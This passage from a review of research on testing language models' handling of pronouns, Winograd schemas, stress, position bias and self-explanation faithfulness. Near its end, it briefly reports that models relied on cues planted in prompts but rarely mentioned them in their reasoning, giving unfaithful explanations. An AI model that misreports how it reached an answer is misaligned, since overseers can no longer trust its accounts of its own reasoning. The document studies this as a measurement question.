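The German translation scores leave out the easier items, in which the pronoun and its antecedent are in the same sentence, so systems can be compared fairly only within a column. The two document systems differ by 1.4 points in choosing pronouns but by 22.7 points in translating them.

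The weaker system wrote *es* too often. When the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, it produced the right pronoun in 94% of cases that needed *es*, but in only 30% of those that needed *sie* and 21% of those that needed *er*. When Post and Junczys-Dowmunt gave it a correct translation up to the word before the pronoun, its score rose from 47.8% to 72.2%, level with the other system's. A contrastive test always supplies this context, because the candidates already contain the surrounding words.

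The Russian scores of about 17% are harder to interpret. A translation gets credit only if it contains the exact words of the reference, so one that keeps the formal "you" but phrases the sentence differently counts as a failure. The share of consistent translations is therefore probably well above 17%, though the test can't measure how far above. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt concede that the matching is imperfect and rely only on large differences.

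### Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of machine understanding that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010, is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included the pair about councilmen and demonstrators. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

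Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give rules for writing such pairs. Both sentences must sound natural, and simple clues must not give the answer away. The rules exclude "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. They also exclude a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a strategy that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, scores 50% on average.

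Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, wrote about three an hour. Schemas are hard to write partly because the form of a sentence also affects how people read a pronoun. In "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators, although the facts are the same as in Winograd's version. The two halves of a schema have the same form, so only knowledge of the world can tell them apart. Schemas therefore leave much of discourse knowledge untested, including how the way a text is arranged makes one entity a more likely antecedent than another.

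In the only official contest, in 2016, six systems tried 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. Two years later, Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to compare the results: "because the trophy is too big" against "because the suitcase is too big". They scored each candidate c in two ways:

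- Full score: P(the whole sentence with c in place of the pronoun)
- Partial score: P(the words after c | the words up to and including c)

Partial scoring leaves out the probability of the candidate itself, an approach Beyer and colleagues later used with the councilmen sentence. In one item, Sam takes French classes from Adam because one of them "was eager to speak it fluently". Full scoring picked Adam, while partial scoring picked Sam. On 273 schema sentences, one of Trinh and Le's models scored 56.4% with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring. A combination of 14 models reached 63.7%, compared with a previous best of 52.8%. Four of the 14 had trained on web documents that Trinh and Le selected for sharing word sequences with the test questions, without using the answers.

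Systems' accuracy on the schemas rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, while people score around 95%. The November result followed further training on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 similar items written by crowdworkers. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to Square One* that such training can supply the facts that the schemas are meant to test. For example, one WinoGrande item implies that steel is harder than wood, which helps with a schema about a ball that crashes through a table.

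Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's creators, conclude that a system can solve the schemas without general commonsense reasoning ability. Some researchers had predicted this. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their choice of antecedent, ten years before Wang and colleagues added "Why?" to their prompt.

### From schemas to ordinary pronouns

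If schemas are harder than ordinary pronouns, a system that does better on schemas should also do better on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024) call this the challenge set assumption in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*. They tested it on 11 datasets, six of ordinary text and five of schemas or similar items.

They compared the instruction-tuned, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Maverick, a much smaller model trained specifically to find coreference in OntoNotes, a collection of annotated news, conversations and web text. Llama's prompt included 32 worked examples. Each item offered a right and a wrong antecedent, so guessing would score 50%. The table leaves out one set of 80 ordinary items because it was too small to support conclusions.

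| Dataset | Kind of text | Maverick (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversations, web | 96 | 87 |
| OntoGUM | Similar, with more genres | 90 | 84 |
| PreCo | English exams | 94 | 88 |
| ARRAU | News and conversations | 90 | 87 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 88 | 77 |
| KnowRef-60K | Altered forum posts, in schema style | 87 | 73 |
| DPR | Schemas with looser rules | 78 | 82 |
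| SuperGLUE WSC | Schemas and pronoun problems | 73 | 77 |
| WSC 273 | The original schemas | 71 | 82 |
| WinoGrande (items about people) | Crowdworkers' schemas | 60 | 80 |

Llama won on four of the five schema-style sets and lost on all five sets of ordinary text in the table. Porada and Cheung suggest that KnowRef-60K is an exception because its items began as real forum posts.

Llama did reasonably well on ordinary text, and Maverick had some advantage from having trained on similar documents. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo scored only 71% on OntoNotes, so much of the original version's lead there probably came from its training data. But the original also led on GAP and ARRAU, which it had not trained on. Schema scores still have some predictive value, because Llama 3.1 8B generally beat an older rule-based program on both kinds of text.

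Ordinary pronouns often agree with only one candidate in gender or number, a clue that schemas are designed to lack. Llama might have neglected this clue, so the researchers added each noun's gender to the prompt for ARRAU. Accuracy rose from 86% to 87%, while adding number instead lowered it to 85%. Llama could use such notes, since it reached 99% when they contained the answer. The researchers also suggested, but did not test, that the right antecedent in a schema is also the noun that would most plausibly replace the pronoun. Next-token prediction is good training for choosing that noun, but in ordinary text the antecedent may not be the most plausible replacement.

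They also combined the systems, using Maverick's answer when Maverick linked the pronoun to at least two other mentions of the same entity and Llama's answer otherwise. The combination scored 84% on the original schemas and 95% on PreCo, slightly better than either system alone. Maverick was apparently stronger on entities mentioned repeatedly, which are rare in schemas of one or two sentences.

### What a well-matched pair controls for

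The formal analysis by Hu and colleagues shows what cancels out when a tester compares two strings. They start with a message m that a speaker wants to express and a small probability ε of expressing it ungrammatically. With some simplifying assumptions, the two strings in a grammatical pair have these probabilities:

log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

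log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ −log ε − log A

A well-matched pair therefore controls for how likely anyone is to express such a message. The remaining difference in probability depends on how unlikely the error is and on the term A, which grows if the bad string could also be a failed attempt at a more common message. The analysis treats A as constant, but the earlier example about moons shows that it can vary. "The moon emerge" is one slip away from both "The moons emerge" and the much more common "The moon emerges", which makes A large and can give the bad string the higher probability.

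In these tests, the probabilities of the good and bad strings rose and fell together across pairs, but less closely when the two strings differed more in meaning. Pairing also made the comparison slightly more accurate. With the best of five scoring formulas, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with about 80% for matched pairs.

The cancellation works differently in discourse. "She still cooks" and "He still cooks" are both grammatical and express different messages, so the probability of the message doesn't drop out. For a continuation x and a context C,

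log P(x | C) = log P(x) + log [P(x | C) / P(x)]

The first term is the continuation's probability without the context, and the second is the change that the context makes. Let C and C′ be the contexts about the grandmother and the grandfather, and a and b the continuations that fit them. The following quantity then depends only on the changes:

[log P(a | C) − log P(b | C)] − [log P(a | C′) − log P(b | C′)]

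The terms log P(a) and log P(b) cancel. A positive result means that swapping the contexts moved the model's preference in the right direction, even if the model got only one of the two items right.

This still doesn't show which part of the context had the effect. "She" may become more probable after "grandmother" because the model links the pronoun to its antecedent, or only because the two words often occur together. The wording of the candidates can also affect the result. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that a model divides the probability of an answer among its written forms, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so a candidate with many equivalent forms can score lower than one with few.

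### Practical checks

Elazar and colleagues propose giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a schema right, so that guessing would be expected to score 25% rather than 50%. RoBERTa, an encoder-only model that they trained on WinoGrande, scored 90% on single schema sentences and 79% on pairs. To test models without such training, they replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences. A model then had to choose, for example, between "large" and "small" after "the trophy is too". On WinoGrande items converted this way, the best of these models, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 58.7% of single sentences and 20.8% of pairs right. They concluded that it performed no better than chance.

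Their own figures indicate instead that the model was using the sentence, but that its general preference for one of the words was usually stronger. The two percentages fit 144 pairs, with both sentences right in 30, one right in 109 and neither right in 5. Random guessing would make "both" and "neither" equally common, at about 36 each. In the 109 pairs with one right answer, the model chose the same word both times. When its choice did change with the sentence, it changed in the right direction in 30 of 35 cases. Testers should therefore report single and paired scores together.

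*Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a French pronoun set that, like the Russian deixis set, is balanced so that a system ignoring context scores 50%. Each of its 100 blocks contains four translations of the antecedent, two masculine and two feminine, and the pronoun has to match the translation's gender. Half of these translations are deliberately inaccurate, so a system can't succeed by relying on the usual French word. One system that used context scored 72.5%. Prompted tests also need to balance the order of the options.

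**Removing the context.** If a model still does well without the information that settles the answer, the items contain some other clue. Elazar and colleagues kept only the part of each schema with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". RoBERTa should have fallen to chance, 50%, but it scored 65% on the original schemas and 53% on WinoGrande. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had already found that simple word associations give away the answer in 37 of the 273 original sentences. In one, "it" is either a fallen tree or a roof and needs to be "repaired", a word associated with roofs more than trees.

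In a second version, Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidate nouns from the sentence, and RoBERTa scored 61% on the schemas. This is weaker evidence of a flaw. The model still had to choose between the two nouns, and a person who reads that something "doesn't fit into" something else because it is too large could sensibly pick "trophy" over "suitcase".

**Items absent from the training data.** RoBERTa got both trophy sentences right from the final clause alone. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the example, which hundreds of articles repeat, though guessing would also succeed one time in four. Porada and Cheung cite an estimate that up to 30% of the original schema items may appear in the training text of Llama and other models. Llama's largest lead over Maverick was on WinoGrande, for which the estimate is close to zero, so memorised items can't be the main reason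 for its success on schemas.

Rewording the items can test for memorisation. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrases the WinoGrande validation sentences so that the gap comes at the end. A model may score lower on the paraphrases because it had memorised the originals or because the new wording is harder. New items avoid this ambiguity as long as they stay private. Davis wrote 60 further schemas in 2015 and, according to Kocijan and colleagues, never published them.

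## Experiments that compare reading probabilities with asking for a judgement

Most of the English tests of coreference and coherence read a model's probabilities, whereas the 2023 translation study asked the model to choose. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other on the same items, so a low score may be due to the test method. Several studies have used both methods on the same models to measure how often this happens.

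### Moving away from word prediction

Hu and Levy tested six models in 2023, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. One of their sentences describes a butterfly as an insect "with four large wings". They measured the probability of "wings" in four ways.

| Method | What the model reads before "wings" |
|---|---|
| Direct | The start of the sentence |
| Simple question | A question about which word comes next, then the start of the sentence |
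| Instruction | A line casting the model as a writing assistant, a request for the next word, then the start of the sentence |
| Complex question | The start of the sentence, a question about the best next word, then "Answer:" |

In all but the complex question, "wings" directly follows the words it completes, so the results depend heavily on ordinary word prediction. In the complex question, other text separates "wings" from those words.

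The other tasks were less like word prediction. In one, the model had to choose whether "arrow" or "interview" was the more plausible ending for "The archer released the". In the grammar tasks, it either judged one sentence at a time or chose the better sentence of a pair.

Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as prompting. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best after an instruction. Prompted answers matched the probabilities less closely as the task and wording became less like word prediction. Showing both sentences of a pair instead of one raised accuracy for every model that scored above chance.

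This is why Hu and Levy warn about negative results, and their warning applies to the 2023 translation study. GPT-3.5's 58% on deixis doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge, because a probability test might have revealed more. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test, since the company did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments for the same reason.

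Their results come from old models, the largest open one having 3 billion parameters, and from prompts without worked examples. The word-prediction task also penalises prompting for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. A model that would begin its reply with "The next word is" gives "wings" a low probability as the first word of the answer, even if it would have produced "wings" later in the reply.

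Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the gap narrows as models grow. They compared 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. Their word-prediction task comes close to testing discourse knowledge, because the final word of each passage depends on more than the last sentence. In one passage, the narrator eats toast and fruit under a tree, and the cool water almost makes up for "the lack of coffee". A reader has to remember the breakfast to guess "coffee".

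Models scored higher when measured directly than when asked, but the difference was smaller in larger models, both for these passages and for grammatical pairs. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training. Its direct score on the passages levelled off early, while its score when asked kept rising, so a tester who only asked would have concluded that the model learned to predict these words later than it did. The evidence is weaker for grammar, where the effect of size was only just significant (p = 0.046) and two of the five model families stayed close to chance when asked, whatever their size.

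Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that reading probabilities was more accurate than prompting for grammar in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models of that size or larger.

### Stress and context

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, made the comparison on a kind of discourse knowledge that the earlier studies had not covered, the placement of stress. Speakers stress the part of a sentence that answers a question or marks a contrast, so which part they stress depends on the context. Writers can show stress with capitals or italics. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of six kinds, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in where the stress falls.

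| What governs the stress | Pairs | Context | Version that fits | Word stressed in the odd version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 52 | A pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else | "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" | "drinks" |
| A question | 50 | "Who did Phil give a book to?" | "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" | "book" |
| "Too" | 50 | The senior engineer got a bonus | "and the JUNIOR engineer got a bonus, too" | "bonus" |
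| "Mostly", "usually" | 40 | Dolly generally pays cash for rugs | "Dolly mostly uses CASH to buy rugs" | "rugs" |
| A denial | 40 | Sarah considered a green shirt but bought a red one | "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt" | "shirt" |
| A follow-up to a denial | 50 | Sandy didn't unlock the door | "The door is still LOCKED" | "door" |

Each pair appeared in eight versions that marked stress in different ways, including capitals, bold and italics, for a total of 2,256 pairs. The 17 models came from Google's Gemma 4 family and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. All were instruction-tuned, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

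Pasternak tested every model in three ways: by comparing the string probabilities of the two versions after the context, by a forced choice between "A" and "B", and by a yes-or-no question about each version. The two kinds of prompt each had two wordings. To cancel any preference for an option's position, every forced choice ran in both orders, and the model passed if

log P("A" | good first) + log P("B" | good second) > log P("B" | good first) + log P("A" | good second).

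The left side adds up the log probabilities of the right answers, and the right side those of the wrong ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when the good version comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. It would answer "A" both times. The right answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, with a product of 0.36, and the wrong ones have 0.1 and 0.6, with a product of 0.06, so the model passes. A model can therefore pass if its probabilities shift in the right direction, even if the shift is too small to change its answer. A similar sum over "Yes" and "No" cancels a general tendency to say "yes".

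A model might also pass without using the context, because writers stress nouns more often than words like "the". Pasternak therefore reran every item without its context. Larger models scored slightly above chance, so the items do contain some bias. They scored much higher with the context, which means that most of their success depended on it.

String probabilities did better than chance in all 17 models. In the small models they also did better than both kinds of prompt, as in the earlier studies. Prompting improved with model size, and forced choice generally did better than yes-or-no questions. In five of the 34 combinations of model and wording, forced choice also did better than string probabilities. These five came from three Gemma 4 models, where the margin was wide, and one Qwen model. The largest of the three Gemma models did better on forced choice with both wordings, reaching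 95.3% with one and 91.7% with the other, and it did so for all six kinds of item. The other two Gemma models and the Qwen model did better on forced choice with only one of the wordings.

Pasternak proposes that models seldom write stress marks without being asked, and that this distorts string probabilities. The contexts had no marking, so capitals or bold type were unexpected. In a forced choice, the marks are already in the prompt, so it doesn't matter how rarely the model would write them. The model also sees both versions at once, which makes it clear what the question is about. Yes-or-no questions also put the marks in the prompt but don't show both versions, and they did poorly.

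A second experiment tested this idea with marks that a model would be very unlikely to write. Pasternak generated ten random strings of symbols and put each one before the stressed word and its mirror image after it, as in "Lucy only @;%swam%;@ yesterday". If the proposal is right, scores from string probabilities should fall more than scores from forced choice. They did, even after correcting for the starting scores, and forced choice now beat string probabilities in 12 combinations instead of five. String probabilities still exceeded chance in every model, so what the models had learned about stress did not depend on familiar marks like capitals.

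The experiment supports the prediction, though it can't separate the two advantages of forced choice. A model that sees the same symbols around "swam" in one sentence and around "yesterday" in the other can infer that they mark stress, whereas a model that scores one sentence at a time has less evidence for this. The explanation is also incomplete, because both versions of a pair contain a stress mark. If the model gave such marks a uniformly low probability, both sentences' probabilities would fall equally and their order wouldn't change. For the explanation to work, the reduction would have to vary from word to word. In that case, subtracting each sentence's log probability without the context should remove much of the problem, and the control runs would provide those log probabilities.

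Pasternak tested only one area of language and suggests trying others where models avoid writing the test sentences, such as non-standard dialects and plainly false statements. Researchers disagree about which measure shows a model's competence. Hu and Levy favour probabilities. Pasternak compares probabilities to production and prompting to comprehension, and considers both measures necessary.

### One pronoun with two readings

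For some questions about discourse, the probability of the next word can't supply the answer. In "John infuriated Bill. He …", the pronoun may refer to either man. The probability of "he" combines the two possibilities:

P("he") = P(John next) × P("he" | John) + P(Bill next) × P("he" | Bill)

Suppose, using invented figures, that either man is equally likely to be mentioned next, and that writers use "he" 80% of the time for John, the subject, and 40% of the time for Bill. The probability of "he" is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and John accounts for two thirds of it. A model's output shows only the total. The 2020 test of GPT-2 avoided this problem by pairing a man with a woman, but this made the pronoun unambiguous. A tester could instead compare continuations that fit only one reading, but the result would then depend on how probable each continuation is in its own right.

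In the example, John and Bill are equally likely before any pronoun appears, but John is more likely after "he", because writers use pronouns more for subjects. This explains why people in experiments choose the subject more often when they have to interpret a given "he" than when they are free to mention anyone. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025), by Lam, Zeng and colleagues, tests four models for this difference.

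The researchers wrote 541 items with implicit causality verbs, some favouring the subject, like "infuriate", and some the object, like "praise". Both people in an item had the same gender. Each item had one version that ended after the first sentence and another that continued with a pronoun. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o with four kinds of prompt: a choice between the two names, a request to continue the text, a yes-or-no question about the subject, and the same question scored by the probability of "Yes".

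The yes-or-no answers came closest to human behaviour in three of the four models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the best case, as percentage-point differences in how often people or the model chose the subject.

| Difference in choices of the subject | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Infuriate" verbs compared with "praise" verbs, no pronoun given | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| The same, pronoun given | 28.8 | 9.2 |
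| Pronoun given compared with no pronoun, "infuriate" verbs | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| The same, "praise" verbs | 35.2 | 31 |

The model's preference for the subject grew by about the right amount when a pronoun was present, but the verb affected that preference far less than it affects people's. Lam and colleagues regard the match in the last two rows as an isolated case. The wording of the prompt is a further reason for doubt. For the version without a pronoun, it asked whether "the pronoun of the next sentence" would refer to the subject. The human task let people use a name, but this question presupposes a pronoun. A careful reader might well answer it as if "he" were already there, so it is unclear what the difference between the model's two sets of answers measures.

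Results varied so much across the other prompts that a test with only one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. When GPT-4o had to pick a name, it chose the subject nearly every time. When it continued the text, it reversed the human pattern and favoured the subject more after verbs like "praise". These results were among the least human, even though people had done the same task. Some of these failures may be due to a missing cue, because the items ended in a full stop or a pronoun, while GPT-2 had shown sensitivity to verbs in 2020 after the word "because".

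### French translations and step-by-step reasoning

Ataee and colleagues compared ways of asking for a judgement but did not measure probabilities. In one of their English–French items, the speaker hasn't been to the river for a while and adds, "It feels great to finally see it." The final "it" must be *la* if the first sentence in French has the feminine noun *rivière*, and *le* if it has the masculine *fleuve*. A second set tests whether word choice is consistent, so a text that uses *attaque* for an attack should not later switch to *assaut*. Each set has 200 items, half of which the researchers used to develop their prompts.

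All 12 models answered the development items, and the researchers dropped some of the weakest before the final test. Each item appeared in both orders. If a₁ is a model's accuracy when the right translation comes first and a₂ its accuracy when it comes second, then

inconsistency = |a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂).

A model that always picks the first option has an inconsistency of 1. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did this on the development items with one of the prompts and scored exactly 50%. A value near 0 does not prove knowledge, because random guessing also gives similar accuracy in both orders. For example, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model had an inconsistency of 0.02 and an accuracy of 48% on the pronoun items with one prompt.

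With the step-by-step prompt, the model had to find the difference between the two translations, trace it to an English word, look for what that word refers to in the first sentence, and check how that referent was translated in the French text. The table shows four models' accuracy on the held-out items with this prompt and with a plain question.

| Correct choices (%) | Pronouns, plain question | Pronouns, step by step | Word choice, plain question | Word choice, step by step |
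|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 88 | 94 | 91 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91 | 84 | 92 | 94 |
| Phi-4 | 90 | 87 | 89 | 92 |

On the held-out pronoun items, GPT-4o was the only one of these four models to benefit from reasoning, despite the claim in the paper's title that reasoning improves translation. With 100 items, a change of 6 or 7 points could be partly due to chance. On the development items, GPT-4o's score also rose, from 84% to 88%, and GPT-4's also fell, from 88% to 78%, but Phi-4 gained 4 points instead of losing 3. Formatting may explain part of GPT-4's loss, because the scoring program counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong.

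Most of GPT-4o's gain came from the order in which it had been less accurate. Its inconsistency fell from 0.07 to 0.01, which implies that accuracy rose from about 84% to 96% in that order and from about 96% to 98% in the other. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly by overcoming a preference for one position. The model was also given steps to follow. A model that succeeds by following them has shown that it can find an antecedent when told to look for one, but not that it knows the pronoun depends on it.

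Ataee and colleagues scored only the final choice, not the quality of the reasoning, so their study has no counterpart to the 2023 explanation ratings. GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral and the smallest Llama hardly reasoned at all, rarely writing more than ten tokens even when prompted for steps.

The models also translated the second sentence of each item themselves. Asking for reasoning first tended to help the stronger models and harm the weaker ones. GPT-4 improved by almost 4 BLEU points on the pronoun items, although similar instructions had lowered its accuracy on the contrastive choices. However, BLEU and the other three measures compare whole sentences with a reference translation, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the model translated the pronoun better.

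### The order of the options

String probabilities have no order effect, because the model scores one version at a time. A forced choice always risks an order effect, and newer models still show it. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used four-option questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. They put the right answer in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and recorded the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions.

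| Best minus worst accuracy (points) | English, answering at once | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to position. The smallest model does stand out, especially with five worked examples in the prompt, which widened its gap to 56.9 points. Above that size, the trend is weak for models that answer at once, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did worse than the 8-billion one. Step-by-step answers helped more reliably in English. Position barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.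 The Chinese and Arabic results matter for translation tests, where the options are often not in English. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, varied by almost 21 points in Chinese.

A model's position bias can be towards either the first or the second of two options. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social judgement, randomised the order of two speakers and counted how often each of 15 models chose the first. Twelve models chose the first speaker between 45% and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second in 60% to 65.5% of cases. A tester who has presented the options in only one order therefore can't correct the score by assuming a bias towards the first option.

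Running both orders solves this, but the two ways of combining the results measure different things. The invented model that chose "A" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 passes under Pasternak's rule but gets one of two answers right under Ataee and colleagues' scoring. Pasternak's rule is suited to testing whether the model can distinguish the two versions. The average over both orders is a better guide to how often its answers will be right.

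## Tests of whether a model's explanation reflects how it chose

The raters in the 2023 translation study could tell from an explanation's text whether it was correct, but not whether it was faithful, because the text doesn't show what influenced the model's choice.

Suppose a tester gives a model the sentence "Julia phoned Robert because she was late" and asks who was late. The model answers "Julia" and explains that "she" refers to a woman. This is correct, but a model that always names the first person mentioned would also answer "Julia", and it could have learned the explanation about gender from grammar books. To find out which cue the model used, the tester has to change the sentence so that gender and order of mention point to different people.

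| Sentence | Answer if the model goes by gender | Answer if it goes by order |
|---|---|---|
| Julia phoned Robert because she was late. | Julia | Julia |
| Robert phoned Julia because she was late. | Julia | Robert |
| Julia phoned Robert because he was late. | Robert | Julia |

If the model answers "Robert" to the second sentence and "Julia" to the third, it goes by order, and its explanation was unfaithful.

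Testers can also plant a misleading cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the correct option is listed first in every worked example, models start to favour the first option. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models also used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. This kind of test works only if the cue influences the model's answer, which seldom happens with newer models.

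### Making the change that the model names

In a counterfactual test, the model itself names the change that would reverse its answer. For Julia and Robert, the test would have three steps.

1. The model reads the original sentence and answers "Julia".
2. The tester asks for the smallest change that would make it answer "Robert". The model suggests changing "she" to "he".
3. The tester makes this change and gives the new sentence to the model in a fresh run, because the earlier answer could influence the new one if it were still in the conversation.

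If the model now answers "Robert", the pronoun affects its answer, which matches its explanation. The order of the names may also affect the answer, but only swapping them would show whether it does.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive and whether one text implied another, so the results are not about discourse knowledge. In one example, a model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative. It then rewrites the sentence as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" and, in a fresh run, labels the new version positive.

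The researchers measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of rewritten texts that reversed the model's answer. They also calculated what share of a model's edits fell inside passages that people had marked as the evidence for the right label. The table gives both measures for the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Model | Flip rate, reviews (%) | Flip rate, inference (%) | Edits within marked evidence, reviews (%) | Edits within marked evidence, inference (%) |
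|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 22 | 33 | 24 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 87 | 44 | 49 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 53 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 94 | 54 | 49 |

The flip rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size. Agreement with people also rose, but even the largest models made about half their edits outside the marked evidence. A model can flip its own answer by changing words that people consider irrelevant, so faithfulness and agreement with human reasons need separate measurements.

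To assess minimality, the researchers measured how much of the original text each edit kept. Most edits left the text largely intact, but this result is hard to interpret without the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer. With one prompt, the smallest Llama model's edited reviews stayed very close to the originals, but fewer than 4% of them changed its answer.

That prompt made the model list the words behind its label before editing them, which usually produced smaller edits that matched the human evidence better. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also lowered faithfulness. Their figures show this for the three largest Qwen models, whose flip rates fell on both tasks, by up to 11 points. But the average flip rate across all models and both tasks was about a point higher than with the plain prompt.

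*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, warns that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. The 2023 translation prompt asked for a choice and a reason together, so the "Why?" may have affected which translation the models chose.

A high flip rate is also easier to reach than it looks, because the plain prompt specified the target label. Any model that can write a clearly positive review will usually succeed. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tasks with so few possible inputs that they could find the smallest change that flipped the model's answer. In one task, a model judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers recorded the model's answer for all 1,600 combinations.

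When asked for any change that would reverse their answer, seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 often turned a cheaper house into the largest one available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, their success rate at reversing the answer fell from 97% to 36%. They found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time on average. The models could name features that mattered, but not the point at which their answers would change.

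### Reversing an explanation

An older test works in the opposite direction, altering the explanation to see whether the answer changes. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, used it on Winograd-style sentences. In one, the speaker has a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants something sweeter, and eats "the ___". One model filled in a template to produce an explanation such as "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". GPT-2 XL then scored the two answers, given the sentence and the explanation.

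The researchers swapped the two nouns in each explanation so that it stated the opposite of the truth. If GPT-2 XL relied on the contrast, its accuracy should have fallen well below the level it reached with no explanation. On WinoGrande, it scored 54.8% without an explanation, 60.3% with the best explanations, and 57.6% with those same explanations reversed. About half the benefit remained after the reversal, so extra text about the two nouns seems to have helped whether or not it was right. Because a different model wrote the explanations, the result shows how much they influenced an answer, not whether a model can report its own reasons.

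Measures of faithfulness can also give different results for the same explanation. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored models' self-explanations with two published measures and found that the choice of measure changed which explanations counted as the most faithful. A claim that a model explains itself faithfully should therefore specify the measure used.

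### Comparing a model with its near-twin

An explanation may pass a counterfactual test without drawing on any information the model has about itself. If a model chooses by gender and also repeats the textbook rule about gender, its explanation will match its choice even though the two are unconnected. To test for a connection, Song and colleagues compared each model's judgements with its own string probabilities and with those of other models. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, none specially trained for the task.

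For two sentences S₁ and S₂, the model's direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

A model's stated preference, ΔMeta, comes from a prompt that asks which of two sentences, S₁ or S₂, is better, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. ΔMeta is the log probability of the answer that names S₁ minus that of the answer that names S₂, averaged over both orders of presentation. If model A has access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than that of another model B.

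This comparison is fair only if B closely resembles A. Otherwise, A's judgements might predict A's probabilities better than B's simply because A's judgements and probabilities reflect the same training. Some of the 21 models were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If A's judgements predict the probabilities of such a similar model just as well as A's own, there is no sign that A has special access to itself.

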